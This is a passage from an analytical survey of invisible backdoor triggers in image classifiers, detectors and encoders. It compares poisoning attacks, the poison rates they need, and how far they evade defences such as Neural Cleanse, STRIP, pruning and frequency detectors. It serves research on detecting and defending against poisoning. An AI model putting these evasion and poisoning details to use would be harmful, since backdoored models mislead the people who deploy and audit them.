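| Trigger | Untouched | Shrunk and padded | Rotated by 15° | Cropped and resized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static mask | 99.86 | 9.72 | 68.42 | 8.96 |
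| BadNets patch | 100 | 22.00 | 77.26 | 39.77 |
| Stripes | 99.92 | 99.86 | 99.80 | 97.62 |
| Blended pattern | 99.82 | 92.39 | 98.95 | 74.34 |
| Refool | 93.87 | 89.59 | 93.22 | 93.63 |
| Poison Ink | 99.92 | 83.12 | 96.94 | 87.46 |

Here the broad stripes did best, and Poison Ink no longer led. The static mask survived rotation fairly well but not resizing. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the classifier had adapted to rotated copies of the mask, which left it less able to recognise copies transformed in other ways.

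Stealth and fragility are still linked, because designers of invisible triggers favour fine patterns, which are harder to see. Poison Ink avoids the problem by training its hiding network on distorted pictures. But those distortions are much the same as the ones in the test, and the other six attacks had no such preparation. Blurring, which isn't named among the training distortions, cut Poison Ink's success rate to 40.60% on CIFAR-10, although the rate was still 90.36% on ImageNet.

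### WaNet and FTrojan

Zhang and colleagues compared Poison Ink with two other invisible attacks on CIFAR-10. One of them, WaNet, bends the picture using a warping field, which sets how far each part of the picture moves. Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) explain in *SoK* that WaNet makes this field by enlarging a small grid of random numbers. The same field bends every picture, but the resulting changes in pixel values depend on what the picture shows.

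WaNet's attacker also controls training. The attacker warps about 10% of the training pictures and gives them the target label, and applies the warp with added noise to another 20%, which keep their correct labels. The pictures with the noisy warp train the classifier to respond only to the exact warp, not to any slight distortion.

FTrojan divides a picture into small blocks. Each block can be described as a sum of wave patterns of different frequencies, from broad gradients to fine ripples, and FTrojan adds its trigger to some of the medium and fine waves. On CIFAR-10 its PSNR was 41.10 dB, which corresponds to a typical change of about 2 levels out of 255.

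When the classifier's training included distorted pictures, FTrojan succeeded 98.21% of the time and Poison Ink 93.48%, averaged over untouched, flipped, padded, rotated and cropped pictures. Without distorted pictures in training, FTrojan's average fell to 59.51% and Poison Ink's to 83.67%. FTrojan still worked every time on untouched pictures, but padding or cropping reduced its success to about 10%, the score on CIFAR-10 of a trigger with no effect. A trigger's robustness can therefore depend on how the victim trains the classifier.

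WaNet's attack success averaged only 26.10%, but Zhang and colleagues let the attacker supply only data, which removes part of WaNet's design. *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (2022) also adapted WaNet to this weaker attacker and found that the noisy, correctly labelled pictures made the attack much less effective.

### How many poisoned images does a faint trigger need?

Zhang and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 tests with less poison. The success rates below are averages over the same five versions of the pictures, so a fragile trigger can score far below 100% even if it always works on unaltered pictures. The paper doesn't say whether the 1% figures for WaNet and FTrojan are also averages. The second column is the root-mean-square change, calculated from the published PSNR.

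| Trigger | Change, in levels | 1% poisoned | 3% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the lowest bits | 0.7 | 10.32% | 10.91% | 15.76% |
| Poison Ink | 1.8 | 10.51% | 94.22% | 93.48% |
| FTrojan | 2.2 | 10.92% | – | 98.21% |
| Static mask | 2.9 | 57.15% | 58.53% | 57.37% |
| WaNet | 6.3 | 10.83% | – | 26.10% |
| BadNets patch | 13.3 | 61.76% | 66.55% | 67.80% |
| Stripes | 14.1 | 98.79% | 99.23% | 99.43% |
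| Blended pattern | 22.0 | 84.79% | 89.39% | 93.06% |
| Refool | 27.4 | 75.86% | 87.16% | 92.79% |

Poison Ink worked well with 1,500 poisoned images but not at all with 500. Its average success rate with 500 was 10.51%, so it can have had almost no success even on untouched pictures. All the triggers that failed at 1% are hard to see, while the four most visible ones lost at most 17 points.

The stripes' 98.79% should not be mistaken for the result of the clean-label attack that Barni and colleagues designed. In the ImageNet tests, 10% of the training set is about ten times as many images as the target class contains, so most of the poisoned images must have had wrong labels. The same was probably true on CIFAR-10, where a correctly labelled attack at 10% would have to alter every image of the target class. When Wu, Chen and colleagues used the stripes at that rate in the *Supplementary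 Material of “BackdoorBench”*, clean accuracy on VGG-19 was 81.69%, while Zhang and colleagues report 92.64% for the same type of network. In the checkerboard paper, the stripes almost never worked with 20 correctly labelled images.

### Is faintness the reason?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a classifier needs more information to memorize a trigger once the trigger is stealthy enough. Some of the best support comes from tests that vary only the strength of a single trigger. *BackdoorBench* reports that Turner and colleagues' attack succeeded far less often when its trigger was faded to less than a fifth of full strength. In *BppAttack*, using fewer colours changed the image more and raised the success rate. Li and colleagues' hidden text and L_2 noise triggers also became easier to learn as they grew.

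*BackdoorBench* also tracked how quickly classifiers learned the blended pattern and the stripes. The error on poisoned training images fell faster when the trigger was stronger or the poison rate was higher.

But the size of the change can't be the whole explanation. The static mask changes pictures less than half as much as WaNet, yet its average was the same at 1% as at 10%, so 500 images were evidently enough for the classifier to learn it. The mask is identical on every picture, whereas WaNet's pixel changes vary, and a classifier can learn a repeated pattern from fewer examples. FTrojan is harder to place because Zhang and colleagues describe its trigger as input-dependent, while *BackdoorBench* lists it among those that are the same for every picture.

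The 2026 checkerboard results are a cleaner counterexample. With only 20 poisoned images, the checkerboard nearly always worked, while random speckle of the same strength nearly always failed. Both patterns are fixed, so the difference must come from their shape. But the checkerboard is several times stronger than Poison Ink, so these results don't show that a change of 2 levels could work with so few images.

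Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues complicates their account. At the same 1% poison rate, Poison Ink succeeded more than 90% of the time when the attacker controlled the training and regularly fed the classifier poisoned images. The 500 images therefore contained enough information to teach the trigger, but had too little influence in ordinary training.

Wu and colleagues found something similar by counting how often a classifier forgets an image. An image counts as forgotten if the classifier gets it right after one pass through the training set and wrong after the next. Classifiers often forgot poisoned images more than clean ones at poison rates of 0.1% and 0.5%, and often forgot them less at 5% and 10%. When there are only a few poisoned images, each can have a large effect on the weights and still be outweighed by thousands of clean ones.

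### FRIB and very small training sets

In *FRIB*, Xia, Yang and colleagues (2022) aim to make an invisible attack that needs few poisoned images. They start from Saha and colleagues' method, which gives a correctly labelled image the features of a triggered one, and argue that it loses some of those features. To restore them, they hide the triggered image inside the poisoned one as a faint watermark.

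On handwritten digits, Xia and colleagues report a success rate of 83.3% for their attack with five poisoned images among 1,700 clean ones (0.29%), compared with 3.3% for BadNets. With 20 poisoned images (1.16%), their attack reached 100%. On traffic signs, at a poison rate of 1.96%, it reached 91.0% and BadNets 82.0%. The lead was smaller on CIFAR-10, at 91.8% to 91.0%, even with a higher poison rate of 5.66%.

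The tests behind these results were small and easy, so they are weaker evidence than they look that stealth doesn't reduce attack success. Xia and colleagues used 30 test images, so 83.3% is 25 successes and 3.3% is one. Each attack only had to make the network misclassify one class as one other, such as 1s as 0s, and the researchers retrained only the last layer. Their ImageNet training set had just 114 clean images, and the attack reached 60.0% success there with 8.06% of the set poisoned.

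Like Saha and colleagues' attack, FRIB hides the trigger only in the training images, so it doesn't test whether a classifier can learn to respond to a faint trigger from a few examples.

### Figures from other groups

Wu and colleagues measured attack success without any defence on CIFAR-10, using a residual network:

| Trigger | 0.1% (50 images) | 0.5% (250) | 1% (500) | 5% (2,500) | 10% (5,000) |
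|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 1.23% | 50.06% | 74.73% | 88.74% | 95.03% |
| Blended cartoon | 56.11% | 93.30% | 94.88% | 99.62% | 99.92% |
| ISSBA | 1.62% | 35.67% | 73.44% | 94.91% | 97.86% |

ISSBA, the hidden-string attack, did worse than the patch at a 0.5% poisoning rate, about as well at 1% and better at 5% and 10%. The blended cartoon beat both at every rate. A classifier may be slow to learn even a trigger that people notice at once. The patch is easy to see, but it covers only 3 by 3 pixels, and *BackdoorBench* suggests that a patch this small is not very robust to random changes made to the images during training.

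WaNet succeeded 89.73% of the time at 10%, far above its 26.10% in the Poison Ink paper. This time the attacker controlled the training, and the higher figure covers only untouched pictures. Success also depended on the type of network. On VGG-19, the patch scored 95.93%, ISSBA 91.86% and WaNet 88.90%. On a vision transformer, ISSBA was again ahead of the patch, at 97.58% to 94.11%.

The benchmark is independent of Poison Ink, but one of its authors, Baoyuan Wu, also helped to develop ISSBA. It is also unclear how strong ISSBA's noise was in these tests. The noise was quite strong in the *Spy-Watermark* comparison, which also used CIFAR-10.

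Wu and colleagues also report that a classifier with an ISSBA backdoor often responds to other strings of the same length. This suggests that the classifier learns a general trace of the encoder more than the particular string, which would explain how it learns from 500 images whose noise patterns all differ.

Abad and colleagues found a much clearer drop in attack success with stealthy triggers. They used networks already trained on other photographs and, in most cases, retrained little more than the final layer. With 2% of the images poisoned, the best success rates were 99% for the patch, 90% for ISSBA and 59% for WaNet. At 0.5%, ISSBA reached at most 50% and WaNet 12%. A mostly frozen network can respond only to features it already detects, which may make faint triggers less effective.

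The patch also had more chances to succeed, because Abad and colleagues tried it in three sizes, five positions and up to three colours. Many of those versions failed. On a dataset with 200 kinds of object, patches in the corners mostly had a success rate near zero. Size made the most difference, and making the patch larger, and so more conspicuous, helped more than adding poisoned images. In one test at a 1% poison rate, widening the patch from 6% to 8% of the picture's width raised its success rate from 40% to over 90%.

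### The same patch in different studies

Success rates for the same trigger can differ more between studies than rates for different triggers differ within a single study. On CIFAR-10, Tajalli and colleagues got a 100% success rate from a visible patch at a poison rate of 0.3%, but Wu and colleagues got 50.06% at 0.5%. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* (2023) reports 91.8% at 0.1%, compared with 1.23% in the benchmark at the same poison rate.

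That last paper selects which training images to patch, which could explain part of the gap. But when *BackdoorBench* compared several ways of selecting images at a 1% poison rate, random selection was one of the two best. Other differences between the experiments, such as the design of the patch, probably contributed.

The same poison rate also means more poisoned images in a larger dataset. A rate of 0.1% is nearly 1,300 images in the full ImageNet collection, compared with 50 in CIFAR-10. At that rate, Wu and colleagues reported success rates on ImageNet of 75.86% for the patch and 98.59% for the blended cartoon, far above the CIFAR-10 figures. Zhang and colleagues varied the poison rate only on CIFAR-10, so Poison Ink's failure at 1% might not carry over to a larger dataset.

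Benchmarks can also omit attacks that do badly. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) left out LIRA, which uses an invisible trigger, because it performed poorly in early tests. The trigger's faintness may or may not have caused this, but omissions like this make invisible triggers look more reliable than they are.

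## Can software find or remove a trigger that people cannot see?

A trigger that nobody notices still has to change what the classifier does, and software can look for signs of that. A defender with the training set can check it for odd images, while one with only the finished model can examine its weights or screen the pictures people submit to it. The papers that introduced invisible triggers mostly report that the defences available at the time failed, but some of those results are weaker than they appear, and later defences look for different signs.

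### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse, a detector from 2019, needs the finished model and some clean pictures. For each label y, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the model give that label to pictures of every other class. It minimises

ℓ(y, f(A(x, m, Δ))) + λ‖m‖₁

Here Δ is the pattern, the mask m sets where and how strongly the pattern covers the picture x, and A applies the pattern to the picture. The first term is small when the classifier f returns y, and the second keeps the mask small. If a backdoor leads to one of the labels, a small mask should be enough to produce that label, while the other labels need much larger masks. The program converts each mask's distance from the median size into an anomaly index, and an index above 2 counts as a detection. The method therefore assumes that one small pattern works on every picture.

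In the abstract of their 2019 paper, Li and colleagues argue that their invisible backdoors can thwart Neural Cleanse. Their tests of the noise triggers gave the opposite result. They used models that recognise 43 kinds of German traffic sign, with class 28 as the target:

| Trigger | Attack success | Classes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Visible square, 4 by 4 pixels | 98.50% | 28, 12, 2 |
| L_2 noise | 91.92% | 28 |
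| L_0 noise | 95.55% | 28, 0 |
| L_infinity noise | 98.57% | 28, 11 |

Neural Cleanse found the true target every time, and it gave fewer false alarms for the noise triggers than for the visible square. Across the three models with noise triggers, it wrongly flagged 2 of 126 clean classes. It did miss the versions of the attacks, including the hidden-text one, that Li and colleagues adapted to this detector, and the claim in the abstract is based on those versions.

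Neural Cleanse recovered only the L_0 trigger in recognisable form. For the other two, it found other small patterns that led to the same label. Li and colleagues explain that a backdoor creates a shortcut in the model towards the target label, and Neural Cleanse can find that shortcut without reproducing the trigger.

Neural Cleanse was less effective against reflections, coloured contours and hidden strings. Liu and colleagues report an anomaly index below 2 for Refool on all five of their datasets. Li, Li and colleagues found that the patterns it reconstructed from their ISSBA models were meaningless, while those for two ordinary triggers showed a white square in the correct corner. For Poison Ink, Zhang and colleagues report that it flagged no label on CIFAR-10 and the wrong one on ImageNet.

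Zhang and colleagues also tried TABOR, a refinement of Neural Cleanse. On ImageNet, it gave the backdoored model an index of 2.31 and a clean model an index of 4.16, so it would have flagged both. It took seven hours per class, or about a month for all 100.

Li, Li and colleagues argue that such detectors depend on the trigger being the same in every picture. That can't be the whole explanation, because *Isolate Trigger* (2025), which proposes a newer detector, found that some classic methods did relatively badly on wave-shaped stripes, which are the same in every picture. It attributes this to their assumption that triggers are small. But the L_2 noise also covers the whole picture, and Neural Cleanse detected it, so size doesn't fully explain the results either.

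*Isolate Trigger* also warns that a detector can have high accuracy and still miss most backdoors, because few classes in a backdoored model are infected. If one class in a 43-class model is infected, a detector that declares every class clean misses the infected class but is still right about the other 42, an accuracy of 97.7%.

### Overlaying and covering pictures

STRIP screens pictures while the model is in use. It blends each submitted picture with several clean ones and compares the predictions. The prediction for an ordinary picture should vary as other images obscure its contents, while a trigger should keep forcing the target label. STRIP measures the variation as entropy:

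H = −Σ p_i log p_i

where p_i is the probability that the model gives to label i. Low entropy means that the predictions hardly change, which makes the picture suspicious.

Li, Li and colleagues found that ISSBA pictures had higher entropy than pictures with a visible or faint square. Zhang and colleagues found that Poison Ink's entropy looked much like a clean model's. Li and colleagues predicted that STRIP would miss their noise triggers too, because blending would break the triggers, but they did not test this.

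The Poison Ink result seems to conflict with another experiment in the same paper. Zhang and colleagues blended pictures with clean ones to see whether that would disable the trigger. The attack still succeeded 85.74% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 73.62% on ImageNet, while accuracy on blended clean pictures fell to 45.77% and 22.78%. STRIP relies on this difference, so it should have had something to detect. The two tests may have blended the pictures at different strengths.

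Other defences locate the region that most influences the prediction and treat it as a possible trigger. This works better on a sticker than on a trigger spread over the picture. The maps that SentiNet uses to find these regions highlighted the square trigger but not ISSBA's noise. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the most influential region of each Poison Ink picture with the clean original, the attack still succeeded 98.84% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 98.01% on ImageNet.

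### Pruning idle neurons

Fine-pruning assumes that the neurons behind a backdoor are idle when the model processes clean pictures. The defender ranks neurons by their activity on clean pictures, removes the least active, then briefly retrains the rest.

Li, Li and colleagues pruned neurons from the last convolutional layer, which scans the picture for local patterns. After they removed 20% of them, the faint square's success rate fell below 10%, while ISSBA's stayed above 95% on both ImageNet and faces. Poison Ink still worked 100% of the time on CIFAR-10 after 90% pruning. On ImageNet it worked 92.6% of the time after 50% pruning, by which point accuracy on clean pictures had dropped significantly.

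Li, Li and colleagues suggest that pruning fails because a trigger that varies from picture to picture needs more neurons, which overlap with those used for ordinary recognition. Their results on faces count against this explanation, because pruning also failed there even though noise made for one face usually worked on another. It may matter more that the noise covers the whole picture.

Refool also withstood neuron removal better than the rival attacks in Liu and colleagues' tests, until they had removed 80% of the neurons. The success rate of Turner and colleagues' attack fell from 76% to 8.3% with 60% removed, and that of Barni and colleagues' stripes fell from 73% to 16.5% with 50% removed.

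Liu and colleagues also retrained the models on clean pictures without pruning. Refool still succeeded more than 60% of the time after 15 passes through the data. The success rate of Turner and colleagues' attack fell to 20% after one pass, and that of the stripes fell to 25% after four. Liu and colleagues conclude that a reflection is a natural feature that is hard to erase. However, they retrained only the final layer, so the earlier layers could still detect reflections as before.

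### Sorting training images by their features

Activation clustering and spectral signatures are methods for finding poisoned images in the training set. They assume that a backdoored model represents poisoned and clean images with the same label differently, because it recognises the poisoned ones by the trigger and the clean ones by the object.

Activation clustering divides the images of each label into two groups according to their features. If the groups are clearly distinct, the label is suspect, and a common rule is to treat the smaller group as poisoned. Spectral signatures instead gives each image an outlier score:

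s(x) = ((h(x) − h̄) · v)²

Here h(x) is the list of features for image x, h̄ is the average of these lists over all images with the same label, and v is the direction in which that label's features vary most. Poisoned images should score highest if they are a minority and their features are far from the average.

For Poison Ink on CIFAR-10, activation clustering correctly identified "airplane" as the infected label. But Zhang and colleagues report that it couldn't find the poisoned images, with a true-positive rate of 0.0002 and a false-positive rate of 0.984. Those rates are too far apart for a method that can't distinguish poisoned images from clean ones, so it probably separated the two groups almost perfectly and then flagged the wrong one. If it had flagged the other group, it would have caught 99.98% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 1.6% of the clean ones.

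The poison rate probably explains the mistake. At Zhang and colleagues' usual rate of 10%, about 5,000 poisoned images join at most 5,000 real airplanes, so the poisoned group may not be the smaller one. A person could identify the poisoned group by looking at a few images from each, because the poisoned one would contain trucks and frogs labelled "airplane".

The test of spectral signatures on ISSBA has a similar problem. Li, Li and colleagues report that clean images received unexpectedly high outlier scores. Their ImageNet training set had 500 images per class, and they gave the target label to 10,000 poisoned images. If they calculated the scores within that label, as the method normally requires, the clean images were outnumbered and therefore the outliers, so their high scores would mean that the method did separate the two groups.

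People could notice this attack without a detector, because the target label would have about 20 times as many images as any other. Even at a poison rate of 2%, it would have about five times as many.

These reversals don't show that the methods work well in general. *BackdoorBench* found both "quite ineffective" on all four of its datasets and calls them unsuitable for further use.

### Cleaning the picture

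A defender who knows what kind of trigger to expect can try to remove it from the images. Liu and colleagues tested this by cleaning the poisoned training images and training new models on them. They used reflection-removal software for Refool, a denoising filter for Turner and colleagues' attack, and subtraction of the exact pattern for the stripes. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

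| Dataset | Refool, before | Refool, after | Turner and colleagues, after | Stripes, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB (German signs) | 91.67 | 85.01 | 18.18 | 17.29 |
| BelgiumTSC (Belgian signs) | 85.70 | 77.78 | 8.33 | 0.88 |
| CTSRD (Chinese signs) | 91.70 | 83.09 | 11.52 | 6.10 |
| PubFig (faces) | 81.30 | 68.42 | 31.74 | 8.34 |
| ImageNet subset, ResNet-34 | 82.11 | 36.93 | 17.69 | 8.45 |
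| ImageNet subset, DenseNet | 75.16 | 28.07 | 12.93 | 7.37 |

Refool held up best on every dataset, but its success rate fell by more than half on ImageNet. Liu and colleagues suspect that natural noise in ImageNet photographs weakens any trigger. Another possibility is that reflection-removal software works better on ordinary scenes than on close-ups of signs and faces. The comparison with the stripes is uneven because subtracting a pattern with a known formula is far easier than estimating an unknown reflection.

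(The 0.88% for Belgian signs also helps with an earlier doubt, about whether Liu and colleagues counted test images that already belonged to the target class. If they had, even a useless trigger should have scored about 11%, so they probably left those images out.)

General-purpose filters did little against Refool. In tests that appear to use the German signs, its success rate was still 90.98% after JPEG compression and 89.84% after a method that smooths out fine noise. A third method, which rebuilds each picture from small pieces of other images, left the success rate at 89.09% and cut clean accuracy from 86.30% to 11.35%.

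Blurring cut Poison Ink's success rate on CIFAR-10 to 40.60%, but it also lowered clean accuracy from 92.92% to 52.53%. On ImageNet, blurring lowered clean accuracy by only 6.72 points, but the attack still mostly worked. Painting the edges grey on CIFAR-10 reduced clean accuracy to 60.98%, and the attack still worked more than half the time. The defender could train the classifier on blurred pictures to regain some accuracy, but the classifier might then learn the blurred trigger as well.

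Text in the lowest bits should be much easier to remove. On CIFAR-10, the text that Li and colleagues usually embed occupies the two lowest bits of each colour value. Setting both bits to zero would erase it and change each value by at most 3 levels out of 255. The text should also be easy to find, because every poisoned picture has identical lowest bits, while two unrelated photographs would normally match in only about half of them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of steganography leaves traces that software can detect, but they didn't test such a detector on their trigger.

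### Traces in the frequencies

The discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses, splits a picture into waves like those FTrojan alters and measures the strength of each. In natural photographs, the strength falls quickly as the waves get finer, on average roughly as 1/f², where f is the frequency. Added noise puts extra energy into the fine waves, where a photograph has little.

Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, built a detector that uses this difference. They trained it on the wave strengths of clean pictures and of copies crudely altered with coloured blocks, random noise, shadows or a faint second picture. It works without access to the classifier and was tested only on triggers that were not in its training data.

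They tried it on Li and colleagues' L_2 and L_0 noise triggers. Half of the test pictures were clean and half had a trigger, so the false-alarm rate follows from the published figures (all in per cent):

false-alarm rate = 100 + detection rate − 2 × accuracy

| Detector trained on | Tested on | L_2 noise caught | L_0 noise caught | Clean pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 99.99% | 100% | 2.3% |
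| GTSRB | GTSRB | 100% | 99.94% | 12.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | 99.95% | 99.98% | 63.2% |
| CIFAR-10, adjusted with 100 clean GTSRB pictures | GTSRB | 99.97% | 99.99% | 17.1% |

A similar detector trained on pixel values caught 56.46% of the CIFAR-10 pictures with the L_2 trigger and none of those with the L_0 trigger. Both triggers are therefore much harder to detect from pixel values than from frequencies, where they are almost always found.

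The false alarms matter more for some uses than others. Suppose 500 of 50,000 training images are poisoned. At the CIFAR-10 rates, the detector would remove practically all of them along with about 1,130 clean ones, which a defender can easily spare. But a system that reads traffic signs could hardly work if it rejected one ordinary picture in eight. Unless the detector is adjusted to the new dataset, it flags most clean pictures, so its high detection rate there is of little use.

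Zeng and colleagues also designed a trigger that avoids these traces. When they retrained the detector on this trigger, it classified 82.49% of the pictures correctly, and the attack's success rate fell from 97.25% to 19.72%. If half of those pictures were clean, these figures imply that the detector caught about 80% of the triggered pictures and flagged about 15% of the clean ones.

The study did not include reflections. Its closest trigger is the blended cartoon, which also lays a second picture over the first. On German signs, the detector trained on GTSRB caught it 99.43% of the time, but the one adjusted from CIFAR-10 caught it only 45.67%. An out-of-focus reflection has few sharp edges and could be even harder to detect this way.

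### Traces in the model's weights

A faint trigger has to have a large effect on the classifier's output, so some part of the network must amplify it. For one channel F of the network, meaning a set of neurons that apply the same filter across the picture, the Lipschitz constant L limits how much it can amplify a change in its input:

‖F(x′) − F(x)‖ ≤ L‖x′ − x‖

If x and x′ are almost the same but their outputs differ greatly, L must be large. A defence called CLP estimates this limit from the weights, without using any pictures, and removes channels where it is unusually high. Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) uses clean pictures. It makes small changes to the weights, chosen to disrupt the model, and removes the neurons that bring out the backdoor when disturbed. FT-SAM, from the 2023 paper on sharpness-aware minimisation, retrains the model in a way that shrinks unusually large weights,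 which tend to belong to backdoor neurons.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, tested 12 attacks against 17 defences, including four based on pruning and five on retraining. They found that defences aimed at the model's weights could easily weaken attacks designed to hide in the picture or in the model's features. They also point to evidence that triggers invisible in the picture can stand out more in the features than visible ones. They conjecture that a smaller change to the pixels needs more influential features to have the same effect.

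Two of the 17 defences, both from earlier papers, improve on Neural Cleanse's search. FeatureRE looks for a trigger in the model's features instead of in the pixels, which helps with triggers such as WaNet's. BTI-DBF trains a network to alter pictures so that the features used for ordinary recognition stay the same while the rest change as much as possible. BTI-DBF doesn't need a separate search for every label.

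Xu and colleagues then designed an attack that leaves weaker traces in the weights, and it resisted the defences better than the other 12.

Some earlier checks on the finished model missed invisible triggers. Zhang and colleagues report that ABS, which stimulates neurons one at a time to see whether any forces a particular label, failed to detect Poison Ink on CIFAR-10. ULPs, which classifies a model by its responses to a few specially designed patterns, also failed to flag the model. Li, Li and colleagues tested ISSBA against a detector that applies a disruptive pattern to the model's inputs and looks for a label whose score rises far more than the others. The target label's score did not rise the most, even after they tuned the detector to give the best chance of detection.

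### Results across many defences

*BackdoorBench* compares defences with a score that rewards a fall in attack success and penalises a loss of clean accuracy:

DER = (max(0, ΔASR) − max(0, ΔACC) + 1) / 2

ΔASR is the fall in attack success and ΔACC is the fall in clean accuracy, both as fractions. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5, and one that completely removes a fully successful backdoor without lowering clean accuracy scores 1. At a poison rate of 5%, most of the 16 defences tested could weaken the backdoors without much loss of clean accuracy. They were most effective against the BadNets patch and less effective against the blended pattern, even though people spot it easily. ANP worked very well on the three datasets with the smallest images or fewest classes, but much less well on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

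A defence can stop a trigger from producing the target label without restoring the correct one. Defended classifiers mostly labelled triggered pictures correctly on CIFAR-10 and German signs, but often did not on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. *BackdoorBench* attributes this to the larger number of classes. A simpler reason may be that the classifier was less accurate on these datasets even without poisoning, when it got only 57.81% of Tiny ImageNet pictures right.

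Poisoning more images sometimes made a backdoor easier to remove. One defence sets aside the images that a network learns fastest and then makes the network unlearn them. Against Turner and colleagues' attack on CIFAR-10, the 500 images it set aside were all clean at a 5% poison rate and all poisoned at 10%. Testing a defence only at high poison rates may therefore overstate how well it works against an attacker who poisons fewer images.

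Most published tests also leave out the harder cases. Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers on defences in 2025. More than 73% of the defences were tested on CIFAR-10 or handwritten digits, only about 20% of the papers used the full ImageNet, and few included invisible triggers. When Abad and colleagues reran selected defences on harder datasets and against stealthier attacks, the defences performed substantially worse. Similarly, a detector for pre-trained encoders caught over 96.9% of an older attack but did no better than guessing against *DSBA*.

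Yang and colleagues tested the 2026 checkerboard trigger against 19 defences and found that none consistently removed the backdoor without a large loss of accuracy.

A frequency detector should in principle easily detect the checkerboard, because the pattern alternates at every pixel and so concentrates its energy in the highest frequencies an image can hold. But Yang and colleagues also report that a modified version withstood defences designed specifically against it.

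## Do invisible triggers work beyond image classifiers?

Most of the defences described so far look for a label that the backdoor makes the model more likely to output. Many image systems don't return a single label. An object detector draws boxes, an encoder produces a list of numbers for other software to use, and a vision-language model writes text. Researchers have planted backdoors with faint triggers in all three, and in classifiers taken from Android apps. Many of these attacks work well, but the researchers rarely measured how visible the triggers were.

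### Object detectors

An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class, a position, a size and a confidence score. In *Mask-Based Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection*, Shin (2024) trained detectors together with a second network that produces faint noise. The noise covers only the part of the picture where the attacker wants an error, such as the area around one car.

Shin tried to make objects disappear, to make the detector label them "person", and to make it find people who were not there. A box counted only if its confidence was above 0.5 and the area it shared with the correct box was more than half the total area the two boxes covered.

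| Detector | Object disappears | Object gets the wrong class | Detector finds an object that isn't there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 98.30% | 95.02% | 87.11% |
| YOLOv3 | 99.44% | 96.52% | 95.17% |
| YOLOv5 | 99.87% | 96.23% | 93.40% |

On clean pictures, the backdoor lowered mean average precision, the usual accuracy score for detectors, by at most 1.2 points.

Disappearance is the easiest of the three to achieve under these rules, because an object counts as gone if its box shifts too far sideways or if its confidence drops from 0.51 to 0.49. Shin also doesn't report how often the same noise makes a detector without a backdoor lose an object, so some of these successes may not be due to the backdoor.

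There is no PSNR or SSIM for this trigger, but Shin changed each pixel value by at most 0.02 for Faster R-CNN and 0.01 for the two YOLO detectors. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, these limits are about 5 and 2.5 levels out of 255, and the PSNR must be at least 34 and 40 dB, respectively. Shin warns that noise over part of a picture can be easier to see than noise over all of it, because the altered area may stand out from its surroundings, especially on a plain background.

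People may notice the detector's error more easily than the trigger. Someone watching the output would see a box marked "person" on an empty road. A missing box is less obvious, and detectors without a backdoor also miss objects.

STRIP blends pictures and checks whether the predictions stay the same. Shin adapted it by averaging its score over all the boxes, but it couldn't separate triggered pictures from clean ones, probably because blending weakens such faint noise. Heat maps of the regions that influenced the detector looked abnormal for all three attacks. This is promising, but Shin gives no detection or false-alarm rate, and already knew what the attack did when choosing which class to inspect.

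### Image encoders

An encoder turns a picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar pictures. Many encoders learn from unlabelled pictures, which is called self-supervised learning. Other people then download the encoder and train a small classifier on its embeddings. A backdoored encoder gives every triggered picture nearly the same embedding as, for example, a picture of a truck, so the classifier tends to label them all as trucks.

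The classifier's training data may contain only clean, correctly labelled pictures, so inspecting it won't reveal the backdoor. People can't easily interpret the embeddings, but software can sometimes detect triggered pictures because their embeddings cluster together. The attack succeeds only if a classifier that someone else later builds for a particular task returns the target label.

Wang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *GhostEncoder*, used a hidden string as the trigger and retrained the encoder to respond to it. They tested the encoders on classifiers for everyday objects (STL-10 and CIFAR-10), German traffic signs (GTSRB) and house numbers (SVHN):

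| Encoder trained on | Classifier's task | Attack success | Same trigger, clean encoder | Clean accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | 96.57% | 8.61% | 76.14% → 76.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | 65.19% | 4.83% | 81.84% → 64.92% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 24.41% | 20.98% | 61.72% → 55.98% |
| STL-10 | CIFAR-10 | 90.28% | 10.02% | 87.36% → 84.97% |
| STL-10 | GTSRB | 67.16% | 3.68% | 76.83% → 70.54% |
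| STL-10 | SVHN | 27.82% | 19.18% | 54.72% → 50.62% |

The attack worked well for everyday objects and hardly at all for house numbers. One traffic-sign classifier lost 17 points of accuracy, although Wang and colleagues describe the attack as preserving accuracy. A user who had tried the clean encoder would notice the drop, but without that comparison they might conclude that the encoder was poor at traffic signs.

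Their only evidence of stealth is a set of example pictures. They report no similarity score and no test with human viewers. They also used a stronger watermark for STL-10 than for the signs and house numbers, so the trigger that produced the 96.57% may have been more visible than the ones that produced the lower figures.

Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, got a very different result with the same kind of trigger. They also started with a ResNet-18 encoder trained on CIFAR-10, chose "truck" as the target and tested on STL-10. The hidden-string trigger succeeded 10.02% of the time and WaNet 10.23%, about the same as a trigger with no effect would score with ten classes, while a white square reached 99.73%. They suggest that an encoder trained without labels has too little guidance to connect a trigger that varies from picture to picture with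 a target.

The GhostEncoder result shows that an encoder can learn such a trigger. The strength of the noise could explain the difference, as it may for the conflicting results on classifiers, but neither paper gives a PSNR. Wang and colleagues also found that the attacker's access matters. The attack success rate was 11.62% when they only added pictures with hidden strings to the encoder's training data and did not retrain the encoder themselves.

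### Scanning an encoder with DECREE

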